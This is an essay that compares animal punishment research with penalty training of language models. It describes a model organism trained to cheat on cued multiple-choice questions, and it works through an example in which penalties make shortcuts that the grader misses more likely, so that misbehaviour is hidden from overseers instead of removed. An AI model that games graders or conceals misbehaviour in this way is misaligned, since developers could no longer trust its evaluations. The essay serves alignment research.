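# Does Punishment Remove Behaviour or Only Suppress It? A Behaviourist Analogy for AI Training

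## The claim about punishment and its application to AI

In the psychology of learning, punishment is an unpleasant event, or the loss of a pleasant one, that results from something an animal does. Behaviourists, the psychologists who explained behaviour by its observable conditions and consequences, studied punishment largly by giving electric shocks to rats and pigeons, and several came to doubt that it works as people intend. They reported that a punished response becomes rare while the punishment lasts but often comes back once it stops, and that the animal mostly learns to avoid the punisher. Some writers on artificial intelligence have applied this claim to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers give low scores to a model's lies or threats, and such outputs become rare. If models respond to low scores as these animals responded to punishment, the scores may have suppressed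 the misbehaviour without removing whatever produces it.

Psychologists never agreed on the claim about animals. E. L. Thorndike held in 1913 that reward strengthens a response and annoyance weakens it. Church (1963) recounts in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* that by 1932 Thorndike had decided punishment weakens it "little or not at all". Church's own survey found no single reliable effect. Punishment often suppressed a response, but sometimes only briefly or not at all, and in a few experiments it made the response stronger. A year later, Solomon (1964) set out in *Punishment* to "decry some unscientific legends" about the subject.

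### A rat, a lever and a shock

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the response it follows more frequent. If a hungry rat gets a food pellet each time it presses a lever, for example, it presses more often. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), B. F. Skinner insisted that this effect on frequency is the only thing that defines a reinforcer. An experimenter finds out whether food reinforces pressing by trying it, and whether the rat enjoys the food is not part of the definition. A positive reinforcer is something added after the response, such as food, while a negative reinforcer is something removed, such as a loud noise or a shock. Both make the response more frequent, so "negative reinforcement" in this vocabulary is not punishment.

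If the experimenter disconnects the food, the rat keeps pressing for a while, then presses less and less. This decline is called extinction, and how long it takes depends on the animal's history. Skinner reports that pigeons which had been fed only occasionally for a response made as many as 10,000 further responses before they more or less stopped. Extinction differs from forgetting because it requires the animal to respond and get nothing. Pigeons that had gone six years without a chance to earn food by a response still made that response many times when they got the chance.

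In Church's illustration of punishment, a rat has learned to press a lever for food whenever a tone sounds. The tone comes on, the rat presses, and a shock begins. The rat squeaks and jumps back, the shock and the tone end, and the rat eats the food. Some trials later, the tone sounds and the rat moves toward the lever but does not press it. In this arrangement, pressing still produces food. In others, the experimenter disconnects the food before the shocks begin. Church rightly distinguishes the two, because a rat that resumes pressing when the shocks stop has an obvious motive only if pressing still produces food.

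Suppression means only that the rat presses the lever less, while removal means that whatever made it press has gone. Avoidance is behaviour that gains strength because it prevents or ends contact with the punisher or its warning signs. A rat is avoiding, for example, when it turns away from the lever more readily each day because no shock follows. One shock can therefore be involved in two kinds of learning at once, as the consequence of pressing and as the event that turning away prevents.

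### Two definitions of punishment

Much of the disagreement over whether punishment works comes from two definitions of the word. Skinner wanted a definition that did not assume punishment has any effect. He started with reinforcers that experimenters had already identified by their power to strengthen behaviour, and defined punishment as the reverse of reinforcement, in which a response removes a positive reinforcer or produces a negative one. His examples are taking candy from a baby and spanking a baby, which count as punishment whether or not the baby's behaviour changes.

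Nathan Azrin and William Holz, in a 1966 chapter that later textbooks follow, defined punishment by its result. University of Idaho lecture slides, *Extinction and Punishment*, paraphrase their definition as a consequence of a behaviour that reduces the future probability of that behaviour. *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment* (Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto, 2019) calls this definition functional and Skinner's procedural, and ties each to a theory. The functional theory treats punishment as a process in its own right and the mirror image of reinforcement, while Skinner's treats it as only a procedure whose effects have to be explained by other processes.

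Suppose an experimenter shocks a rat for every press, for a week, and the rat presses as often as before. Skinner would say that the experimenter punished the rat and the punishment failed. Azrin and Holz would say that no punishment took place, because they define punishment functionally, as something that reduces behaviour. In Skinner's sense, "punishment does not work" is therefore a claim that experiments could disprove. In the functional sense it is a contradiction, and the reply "of course punishment works" is no better, because it is true whatever happens in the experiments.

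The narrower claim, that punishment suppresses behaviour only for a time, is factual under both definitions. A shock that halves a rat's rate of pressing for an hour has reduced the probability of pressing, even if the rat is back at its old rate the next morning. But the claim needs a timescale, and dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2020), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, the second part of their history, find this a weak point in Skinner, since it is unclear how long "temporary" is and what criterion distinguishes it from "permanent".

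Church saw no logical reason to prefer Skinner's kind of definition. He thought psychologists of the time tended to prefer it because animals escape from shock far more reliably than they stop doing what caused it. Few experimenters checked whether animals would learn to escape the shocks they used, and some of those shocks lasted less than a tenth of a second, probably too short for a pigeon to learn to escape.

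Skinner did not always believe that punishment only suppresses behaviour. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto show that in 1935 he treated shock as the simple opposite of food, weakening a response as food strengthens it. By 1938 he doubted this. They suggest that one reason was his idea of a "reserve", a stock of responses that reinforcement builds up and extinction drains. His experiments suggested to him that punishment left this stock untouched. He gave up the reserve around 1950, when animals on intermittent reinforcement were found to make far more unrewarded responses than any such stock could account for. He kept the conclusion about punishment that had rested on it, although only the experiments now supported that conclusion.

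Most behaviour analysts now favour the functional definition. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a defence of therapies based on behaviour analysis, stresses that punishment in this sense requires no pain, fear or discomfort. If a passer-by calls a driver inconsiderate for taking up two parking spaces, and the driver does it less often afterwards, the remark was a punishment. Because it doesn't require suffering, the functional definition is easy to apply to a machine. But only the procedural definition leaves open whether punishment removes behaviour, so any discussion that treats this as an open question has to use the procedural one.

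### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that training changes. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, then train it further on examples of good answers to users' requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns by imitation in both stages, and nothing in supervised fine-tuning marks any answer as bad. Bad answers enter only in the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers build a scoring program that mimics people's preferences and adjust the model so that its outputs score well.

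He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first made a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Theirs cheats at multiple-choice questions. When a question includes a planted cue, such as a statement that a senior MIT researcher says the answer is E, the model picks E even though E is wrong. To remove the cheating by imitation, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 cued questions, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. To remove it by scores, they had the model write four answers to each question and gave +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. The training program compares each score with the average of the four, then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

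In this kind of training, a penalty is a below-average score. If three of the four answers are true and one is the planted option, the average is 0.5. The planted answer, at −1, is 1.5 below that, so answers like it become less likely. If all four are the planted option, the average is −1 and no answer falls below it, so the scores don't change the model. Unlike a rat that is shocked for every one of four presses, a model that cheats in all four answers therefore gets no penalty. When scores are finely graded, a fairly good answer can be penalised because the other three were better.

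The probability that a penalty takes from one answer has to go to others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separated the two halves of scored training and found that models improved at mathematics even when the researchers only penalised wrong answers and never rewarded right ones. The probability moved to other answers that the model already rated as plausible. (The title uses "negative reinforcement" for penalties, as Skinner did in the 1930s and not as he did in 1953.)

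A penalty in AI training is nearly always a punishment by the functional definition, since it makes the output it follows less likely. It fits Skinner's definition less easily, because that definition requires something the learner will work to get rid of. The score goes to the program that adjusts the weights, and the model does not encounter it as an event the way a rat encounters a shock.

### The dog that stops growling

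In a 2025 essay on how people treat chatbots, Nicholas Andresen compared training AI models to stop expressing feelings with making dogs less aggressive. AI companies trained their models this way after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love to a newspaper columnist in 2023. The training appeared to work, but Andresen suggested that it might not have. Breeders can mate the calmest dogs over many generations until the aggressive disposition itself dwindles. An owner can instead punish a dog each time it growls. The growling stops, but the dog may be as aggressive as ever and may now bite without warning. Andresen thought training from human feedback looked more like the owner's method. He wrote that a penalised model may keep the ability to produce emotional text and learn only where showing it brings a penalty.

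The dog illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. The first version of the essay instead used medieval England, where frequent executions had supposedly bred a less violent population. After a reader pointed out that Andresen had credited this contested hypothesis to the wrong source, he replaced it with the dog, explaining in a comment that it made the same point without the baggage. What the essay said about language models did not change. The contrast between breeding and conditioning also doesn't settle which one training resembles, because all three change something internal. Breeding changes a line's genes, conditioning changes a dog's nervous system, and training changes a model's weights.

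The rat and dog examples illustrate different risks. The rat may start pressing again after being punished for it. The dog may never again show the sign of aggression its owner punished, but it may still bite, which nobody punished. A developer who penalises a model for cheating takes the first risk, that the penalised behaviour will return. If the developer instead penalises the model for writing that it intends to cheat, the risk is that it will cheat without writing so first. Evidence that penalised outputs come back is relevant to the first risk but is little help in assessing the second.

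### Three tests of removal

Anyone who claims that training has removed a behaviour, rather than only suppressed it, is predicting how the animal or model will act in conditions that researchers can create.

**Recovery** is the return of the behaviour after the penalty ends. To test for it in a rat, the experimenter switches off the shock and counts the presses. The equivalent test for a model is less clear. Developers commonly stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so the model stops learning when the penalties end, whereas a rat without shocks can still learn that pressing is safe again. Further training without the penalty is a closer match. He and colleagues train their treated models on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples and check at intervals whether the cheating has come back.

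**Renewal** is the return of a punished behaviour when the setting changes. If a rat is trained to press a lever in one box, punished for pressing in a second, and then returned to the first, it often starts pressing again. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that the same happens after extinction. This is a problem for Skinner's view that extinction is an effective way to remove a response and punishment a doubtful one, because by this test neither is sure to remove it. A model's setting is mainly the text it is given, so the equivalent test is to use a prompt unlike those in which it was penalised.

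**Relearning.** This test checks whether the behaviour is relearned faster than a learner that never had it would learn it. A rat that has stopped pressing the lever in every box may still need only a few pellets to start again. He et al. retrain their treated models on the same data that first taught them to cheat. A quick return proves little by itself, because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch. Before it was trained to cheat, one of their models already switched from a right answer to the planted one on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise get right; the training raised this to 70.3%. The fair comparison is with a copy of the original model that was never trained to cheat and is now given the same data.

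Relearning is the strictest of these tests, and how much it matters depends on who can train the model later. If a model stays on its developer's computers and gets no more training, a behaviour that only retraining would bring back may do no harm. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which could bring the behaviour back.

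## What the animal experiments found

Thorndike's early view of punishment came from his work with cats in puzzle boxes. He changed his mind after experiments with people, in which he said "right" or "wrong" after each response. Skinner recounts that "right" strengthened the response it followed, but "wrong" did not weaken it. In Thorndike's later theory, punishment acts only indirectly, by making behaviour more variable.

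The word "wrong" is a very mild punishment. Skinner thought this made the result more informative, because a single word can punish without upsetting the learner in the ways severe punishment does, which can look like a weakening of the response. W. K. Estes, who published with Skinner in 1941, was less satisfied. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) recalls wanting to see whether more severe punishments would have effects as large and as uniform as those of reward.

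### Skinner's arithmetic

Skinner's own 1938 experiment also used a mild punisher. Mayer and Carvalho Neto (2016) describe it in *A Systematic Replication of Skinner (1938) Using a Hot Air Blast*. Over three sessions, eight hungry rats pressed a lever that delivered food for the first press after every four minutes. Skinner then disconnected the food and gave the rats two more sessions of two hours each. For the first ten minutes, the lever slapped the paws of four of the rats whenever they pressed it. Those four pressed less than the others while the slaps lasted. Once the slaps stopped, these rats abruptly sped up, and by the end of the second session the two groups had made about the same number of presses.

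In 1953 Skinner explained why the total number of presses matters. The number a rat makes in extinction is fairly predictable from its history of reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 rewarded presses lead to 200 unrewarded ones, and 25 lead to 120. If one punishment takes away exactly what one reward adds, a rat with 50 rewarded presses and then 25 punished ones should make 120 unrewarded presses, the same as a rat with only 25 rewarded ones. Skinner reported that in a similar experiment the punished rats pressed more slowly at first, but "eventually all responses came out", which in this example would mean all 200. He therefore called the effect a temporary suppression. He added that even after severe and prolonged punishment, the rate eventually is no lower than it would have been without punishment, but ten minutes of slaps could not establish this.

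Mayer and Carvalho Neto repeated the experiment with six thirsty rats that pressed for water. For three of them, each press in the first ten minutes of extinction set off a household hair dryer, which blew hot, noisy air for five seconds. These rats averaged 14 presses in that time, against 80 for the others. After four hours of extinction, the two groups' average totals were almost identical, at 649 and 652. But the punished rats varied widely. One made 836 presses and another 451, which were more and fewer, respectively, than any unpunished rat made. An average of three rats that differed this much is weak evidence that punishment does not reduce the total number of presses.

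The experiment may also have used too few blasts to reveal a lasting loss. Each of these rats received between 11 and 16 blasts, but had earlier spent two one-hour sessions earning a drop of water with every press. If one blast cancelled one drop, the blasts would have undone only a small part of that training, and so small a loss would hardly show among six rats. The experiment does establish that a few mild punishments can stop most pressing for ten minutes, and that most of it can return within hours. Mayer and Carvalho Neto suspect that the blasts only disrupted what the rats were doing, and that rats need longer exposure to learn that pressing causes the blast. In an earlier experiment by Carvalho Neto's group, hot air reduced pressing by about 90% for 20 sessions, but the punishment remained in force throughout.

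### Estes's experiments with shock

Electric shock gave Estes the strong, uniform suppression he was looking for. The stronger the shocks and the longer he continued them, the less the rats pressed the lever and the longer the effect lasted. For a while he thought punishment might simply be the opposite of reward, but the way the pressing came back made him doubt it.

In Estes's Experiment F, one group of rats pressed for food on the four-minute schedule for an hour and another group for five hours. Estes then disconnected the food for 40 minutes and shocked both groups for every press. On each of the next four days, the rats spent an hour with the lever but received no food or shocks. A control group trained for one hour and went through the same sessions but was never shocked.

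The control rats pressed less each day, as is normal in extinction. The punished rats began well below them, but their pressing increased after the shocks stopped. Those with one hour of training reached the control group's level, and those with five hours rose above it, which Estes calls "compensatory recovery". But the only control group had trained for one hour, so only the one-hour punished rats are a fair comparison, and the five-hour rats may have pressed more because they had trained for longer. Even so, the rise in pressing is hard to explain if shock merely speeds up extinction, because pressing should then have kept falling. Estes concluded that punishment involves a process separate from extinction, with its own timing.

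Experiment J tested how much of the suppression was tied to the box rather than to pressing. Estes trained rats on the same schedule, then stopped the food and shocked every press for ten minutes. He then removed the levers and put one group back in the boxes for two one-hour periods, while the other group stayed out. Both groups then had six hourly sessions with the lever and without food or shock. The rats that had sat in the boxes recovered much faster. With no lever to press, they could have learned only that the box no longer brought shocks, not that pressing was safe. So a large part of the suppression was a reaction to the box, and it faded when the rats spent time there without being shocked.

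### When suppression lasts

Estes also noted that a long period of severe punishment could apparently delay recovery "indefinitely", and he considered this the main difficulty for his early theory. Mayer and Carvalho Neto report that Boe and Church repeated Skinner's design in 1967 with shocks of several strengths. The punished rats pressed less than the unpunished ones even at the weakest setting, 35 volts. Suppression was still present after nine hours of extinction, more than twice as long as Skinner had waited. This result contradicts Skinner's statement that the rate always catches up.

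Differences in the strength of the shock explain much of the disagreement. Solomon describes what happens to a response that an animal has learned for reward as the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. At the bottom of the range, rats, cats and dogs notice the shock, and may use it as a cue, but keep responding. With more current they stop, but the response later recovers completely. With still more it recovers only in part, and at the top of the range experimenters see no recovery. Solomon cites a 1961 paper by Azrin and Holz as showing that changing the intensity alone can produce any of these outcomes. How the shock is introduced also matters, because one that reaches full strength gradually suppresses the response less than one that starts at full strength.

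Storms, Boroczi and Broen (1962) reported one of the longer-lasting effects in *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats*. Their rats had gone 23 hours without food, yet when punished they stopped pressing for it and did not resume for two weeks. The experimenters then withheld food for 47 and 71 hours, and one of four rats began pressing again. Punishment had not removed the behaviour in that rat, since greater hunger brought it back. The other three may have lost whatever made them press, or they may have needed a stronger motive than three days without food. Breed also matters, since the same group later found albino rats more resistant to punishment than hooded ones.

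In their 1966 chapter, Azrin and Holz held that punishment directly lowers the probability of a response, and that this loss is virtually irreversible once punishment has stopped the response completely. If milder punishment had only reduced a response, they expected it to return when the punishment ended, sometimes above its old rate for a time. They therefore agreed with Skinner that responses recover after mild punishment, but they did not think recovery was the general rule.

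How long the effects of punishment last also depends on whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon points out that most of the experiments that found temporary suppression offered no alternative, so the animal had to risk a shock or go hungry. In 1943, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. When the animals gave it up, the experimenters opened a new route that also led to food. The animals never took the old one again. In Solomon's view, even a very weak punisher can have very long-lasting effects if the animal has such an alternative.

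An extreme case occurred in his own laboratory, where trainers swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the trainers later offered only horsemeat, the puppies starved. These were preliminary observations, but others had reported that a moderate shock during a meal can permanently stop dogs and cats from eating in that situation. The order of events is crucial. If the shock comes before the meal and signals that food is available, a trained cat may start eating within five seconds.

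Punishment reduced how often the puppies ate meat about as far as it could, but they were still able to eat it and still hungry. Punishment can therefore suppress a behaviour completely and lastingly without removing it, and how long the behaviour is absent is poor evidence of whether its causes remain.

### Escape from the punisher

All these experiments measured how often an animal made the punished response. Azrin, Hake and colleagues (1965), in *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, also let the animal escape. It could respond for food in a situation where responding was also punished, or make a different response that moved it to a situation without punishment. As the punishment grew more intense, the animals made fewer of the punished responses and escaped more often. This pattern held under three different food schedules.

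The animals escaped even when this meant getting food less often. They also kept making the escape response when it worked only after a set number of attempts or a set time. Most importantly, they escaped even from mild punishments that had barely reduced their responding when escape was impossible. An experimenter who counted only the punished responses would have concluded that these punishments had almost no effect, although the animals would work to escape them.

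This is good evidence for the behaviourists' claim that punishment teaches an animal to avoid the punisher, at least when the apparatus gives it a way to do so. It also makes suppression harder to measure, because an animal that leaves the punished situation will respond less there even if it is as inclined as before to respond elsewhere.

### Return in another setting

Punished behaviour can also return when experimenters move the animal back to where it learned it. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes a version of the renewal experiment that Marchant and colleagues introduced in 2013. It resembles the situation of a drinker who gives up alcohol because of its consequences. Rats learned to press a lever for alcohol in one box, then pressed less in a second box, where pressing still produced alcohol but sometimes a shock too. In a final test with neither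 alcohol nor shock, they pressed more in the first box than in the second. Later experiments found the same with cocaine, as did Bouton and Schepers with food in 2015.

To check whether the rats had simply become afraid of the second box, Bouton and Schepers gave other rats the same number of shocks at the same moments, whatever those rats were doing. These shocks had no lasting effect on pressing, so the punished rats must have learned something about pressing itself. This seems to conflict with Estes's Experiment J, in which the box mattered a great deal, but Estes had punished his rats for only ten minutes. Bolles and colleagues found that rats first learn to fear the surroundings, and that the effect specific to the punished response emerges towards the end of the first session. In a later experiment with two levers, rats at first froze at the sight of either one. After more sessions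 they froze less, left the punished lever alone and pressed the safe one more.

Behaviour can also return after extinction, so these findings don't make punishment the worse treatment. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) found renewal in rats that had never received a shock. Extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds new learning that depends on the setting. Direct comparisons have found about as much renewal after punishment as after extinction, and about as much recovery after a week's rest.

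When pressing produces food again, rats that have been through extinction relearn it faster than they first learned it, whereas punished rats take about as long as they did the first time. Punished rats still retain the original learning, because rats with the same history of punishment press again as soon as they return to the box where they first learned. Their slow relearning is therefore more likely to mean that they learned to hold back while food was available than that punishment removed the behaviour. The return of food changes little for them, but for rats in extinction it restores the conditions in which they used to press. Testing rats only where they were punished can therefore miss learning that would show up elsewhere.

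Behaviour may return in similar ways after extinction and punishment, but for different reasons. Marchant and colleagues review experiments in which researchers temporarily silenced the basolateral amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about both threats and rewards. When rats returned to the original box, this made them seek less cocaine if they had gone through extinction, but more if they had been punished.

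### Shock as a signal

In 1966 Azrin and Holz reinterpreted Estes's result by treating the shock as part of the setting. Estes started the shocks when the food stopped, so his rats had never been shocked while food was available. They could have treated a shock as a signal that pressing would not produce food. When the shocks ended, conditions again resembled those in which pressing had produced food, so the rats resumed. On this reading, pressing would have returned even if the shocks had not hurt.

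Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. Three groups of rats went through four phases. Pressing earned food only in the first phase, and the groups differed in when pressing brought shocks.

| Group | Phase 1 (food) | Phase 2 (no food) | Phase 3 (no food) | Phase 4 (no food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock from the start | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
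| Alternating | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| Estes's order | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

Only the group that followed Estes's order received its first shocks when the food stopped. Rats in the other groups had received shocks and food together, so they had no reason to treat a shock as a sign that food was gone. If signalling explained everything, only the Estes group should press more once the shocks ended.

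Shahan and colleagues found some evidence of signalling in that group. All the other changes in pressing appeared to result from the unpleasantness of the shocks, as the experimenters introduced or removed them. Azrin and Holz were therefore partly right about Estes's rats, but an animal can also resume a response simply because responding no longer hurts.

Shahan and colleagues accept that punishment may have temporary effects in many circumstances. But they reject the conclusion, which psychologists drew partly from Estes's work, that punishment and reward must therefore be different kinds of process. That conclusion assumes that reward strengthens a response directly, which they think is mistaken. Extinction gives some support to their doubt, since the effect of reward can also be temporary. A rat that presses a lever for food presses less once the food stops.

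## Why punished behaviour stops, and what a penalty does to a model

Shock can stop a rat from pressing a lever, but psychologists disagreed about how. If shock creates a fear that suppresses pressing, the rat should press again when the fear fades, whereas if shock undoes what the rat learned about the lever, the rat should have to learn it again. Skinner and Estes both came to think that the original learning survives, but they disagreed about what keeps the rat from acting on it.

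### Skinner's three effects

In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner distinguished three effects of punishment. The first is immediate disruption. If a parent pinches a child for giggling in church, the pinch sets off reactions that the child cannot combine with laughing. The giggling stops, but the child may giggle just as much the next Sunday. A sudden deafening noise can interrupt someone's dinner in the same way, even though it has nothing to do with eating.

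The second effect is conditioned emotion, an emotional reaction to a harmless event that has come before a painful one. When the child next starts to giggle, this brings back some of the fear that came with the pinch, and the fear interferes with further giggling. Skinner explained guilt this way. He also warned that the emotion can spread too far, so that punishing sexual behaviour, for example, may later interfere with sex in marriage.

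Skinner thought the third effect, avoidance, was much more important. As a rat nears a lever that has shocked it, the lever becomes more threatening. Turning away reduces the threat, and this relief reinforces turning away. The rat learns to do something else, which may only mean holding still. Its tendency to press the lever is as strong as before, but now competes with this new behaviour.

This account explains why punished behaviour recovers. While the rat avoids the shocks, the warning signs stop frightening it. Turning away then brings less relief, and the rat starts pressing again. Another shock would make the signs frightening again and restart the cycle. Skinner's 1938 book had explained the effect of punishment by conditioned emotion alone. Fifty years later, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he wrote that he "could have added"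 the strengthening of competing behaviour.

### Estes's two theories

Estes also started from conditioned emotion. In 1941 he and Skinner found that a signal that regularly comes before a shock suppresses whatever a rat is doing, even if the rat's behaviour has no effect on the shock. Estes proposed in 1944 that punishment works mainly by making the animal afraid of the sights and sounds that go with the response. If so, shocks that come at random should suppress lever pressing too, and in his experiments they did. His proposal also explained why rats recovered faster after spending time in the box without a lever.

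But fear should fade, whereas severe punishment could apparently delay recovery indefinitely. Estes therefore added avoidance to his explanation, suggesting that, given enough time, withdrawing from the lever becomes a learned response in its own right. Most later theories combined fear and avoidance.

By 1967 Estes considered avoidance "the weak link", since no one had directly observed the supposed avoidance learning. Strong shocks suppress pressing quickly and reliably, yet it is often very hard to train animals to avoid similar shocks. The effect of a shock also depends on why the animal responds. Shock suppresses a response that earns food, but may fail to suppress, or may even increase, one the animal learned in order to avoid shock.

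*Punishment: Method and Theory* (Dunham, 1971) reports an experiment that measured the alternatives directly. Nine gerbils could shred paper, eat or drink, and each was shocked for one of the three. In every gerbil, the punished activity declined and exactly one other activity rose above its earlier level. For example, all three gerbils shocked for eating shredded more paper. But the punished activity fell quickly, while the alternative was at first disrupted and then rose slowly. The increase can hardly have caused the decline, since the decline came first, and this is good evidence against avoidance as the main cause of suppression, at least in its early stages.

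In his revised theory, Estes replaced competing responses with competing motives. A response needs both a cue, such as the sight of the lever, and support from a drive, such as hunger. Pain, or the expectation of it, inhibits the support from hunger. The rat still associates the lever with food but temporarily lacks the motive to act on that association. The theory also explains why shock does not always suppress a response that the animal makes to escape it, since pain supplies the motive.

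Estes expressed the theory as a simple formula. The probability that a punished animal responds on any trial is the probability for an unpunished animal multiplied by (1 − a), where a is the strength of the punished animal's expectation of shock. Suppose unpunished rats would respond on 60% of trials. If a is 0.5, punished rats respond on 30%. As a falls to zero, the two groups become equal again. Under the theory, punished rats can even come to press more than unpunished rats when both are free to press at any time. A rat that has stopped pressing doesn't learn that the shocks have ended, but it also doesn't learn that the food has ended. When it resumes, it may expect food more strongly than rats that have kept pressing without getting any.

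The theory explains less well why rats with two levers eventually stop pressing the one that brings shocks but keep pressing the other. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, attribute this to the rats learning which response causes the shock. They agree with Estes that unpleasant events inhibit the motivation for reward, but consider the process poorly understood.

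Azrin and Holz proposed that a shock can signal the absence of food, an explanation that requires neither fear nor a loss of motivation. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that where shocks accompany food, a shock can instead signal that responding will bring food, and so increase responding. But a signal matters only if it is informative. In *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule*, Kling (1970) trained nine animals under two alternating conditions, each with its own cue and rate of reward, and then added punishment to one of them. Punishment suppressed responding, but there was no evidence that it acted as a signal. Kling's preferred explanation was that the existing cues had made punishment redundant as a signal. Estes's rats, by contrast, had no such cue when their food stopped.

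### The arithmetic of a penalty

A language model writes word by word, but the effect of a penalty is easier to follow in a model that chooses among a few whole responses. The model gives each response i a raw score zᵢ, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If response i earns reward rᵢ, the model's average reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Training moves each logit in the direction that raises this average. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward for that response, and adding them up, gives the rate at which the average reward changes:

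∂r̄/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The expected change in a response's logit is therefore proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

Suppose a model can complete a programming task honestly, by a shortcut that the grader notices, or by a shortcut that the grader misses. Only the visible shortcut receives a penalty of −1, so the average reward is −0.5. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1, and of about 65 such steps, found by repeating the calculation.

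| Response | Starting probability | Reward | First logit change | After 1 step | After about 65 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shortcut | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.406 | 0.01 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | 0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.363 | 0.81 |
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.230 | 0.18 |

After one step, the unnoticed shortcut has gained about twice as much probability as the honest answer, although both earned the same reward. It gains more because it was more likely to begin with, and its lead grows with every step. By the time the visible shortcut is down to 1%, the honest answer is less likely than at the start, and the two shortcuts together have risen from 80% to 82%. A developer who counted only visible shortcuts would think the training had almost fully succeeded.

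By the same arithmetic, a penalty can make honesty more likely. If the honest answer had started at 0.3 and the unnoticed shortcut at 0.2, the honest answer would have ended at 81%. Which behaviour a penalty promotes depends on what the model was already likely to do instead. Animals can behave similarly. Dunham describes pigeons that pecked a key for grain and sometimes pecked the wall beside it. When the experimenters punished pecks at the key, the birds pecked the key less and the wall more.

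The example is simplified because it lets training adjust each logit separately. In a real model, the same weights help produce many responses, so a penalty on one shortcut may also raise or lower the probability of the other.

### Fading penalties and interchangeable rewards

If a response with probability p earns a reward of −1 and all others earn 0, the formula gives a push of −p(1 − p). The push is −0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about −0.01 when p is 0.01. The penalty therefore has less effect as the response becomes rare, and never brings its probability to zero. A rat that has stopped pressing also escapes further punishment, but in Skinner's account the suppression then slowly wears off. Nothing in the formula raises the response's probability again.

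Punishment and reward are also interchangeable in the formula, because only the differences between rewards affect the result. If the developer replaces the rewards (−1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 1), the visible shortcut gets nothing and the other two responses get 1. The average rises from −0.5 to 0.5, but each response's distance from it stays the same, and so do the expected logit changes. For rats, replacing shock with food does make a difference, because the two act on different motives and, in Estes's theory, one inhibits the other.

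Skinner recommended rewarding a desirable alternative instead of punishing, partly because punishment has harmful side effects. For a model, this advice helps only if the reward separates honesty from the unnoticed shortcut. Rewards of (0, 0, 1) change the three logits by −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16, so both shortcuts become less likely. But a grader who could give those rewards could recognise the unnoticed shortcut, and could penalise it equally well. The improvement comes from the grader's better information, not from using rewards instead of penalties.

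In practice, developers score only the outputs that the model produces in training, so no scheme can penalise a response that never appears in the samples. The two sets of rewards can also act differently when the model produces one answer and the developer uses the raw reward. The rewards (−1, 0, 0) then change the model only when that answer is the visible shortcut, lowering its logit by 0.5 and raising those of the two alternatives by 0.3 and 0.2. Under (0, 1, 1), an unnoticed shortcut receives a reward of 1, and the logits change by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. Honesty becomes less likely merely because the model did not answer honestly that time. Over many samples the two schemes have the same average effect at the starting probabilities, but any one run may drift towards whatever the model produced early. Many training programs subtract the average score of a group of answers, which removes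 this difference between the schemes.

### Training on penalties alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern for single words. A penalty lowers the logit of a word in a wrong answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the word's current probability, and raises every alternative in proportion to its own probability. It hardly affects words the model is nearly certain of, such as those that grammar requires, because 1 − p is close to zero. Zhu and colleagues think this lets penalties correct mistakes without erasing basic knowledge.

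The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from penalties for wrong answers and another only from rewards for right ones. On a single attempt, the original model correctly answered 63.2% of new problems from the same collection. Penalties alone raised this to 75.7%, and rewards alone to 74.1%. A standard method that used both reached 76.6%.

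The versions differed more when the researchers allowed 256 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The original model and the penalty-only version both solved 96.9% of the problems, while the reward-only version solved 91.2%. Rewards had concentrated probability on the correct solutions the model happened to find, which made other correct solutions less likely. Penalties had left probability spread over more alternatives.

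Penalties also brought out an ability the model already had. Qwen3-4B can answer directly or after long reasoning, and with reasoning it scored 94.5% on a single attempt. Penalty-only training raised its direct-mode score to 94.0%, while reward-only training brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge and do not teach it entirely new behaviour.

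The kind of error matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to produce errors with plausible reasoning. The formula suggests that random wrong answers help less partly because the model would hardly ever give them, so they have little probability to lose.

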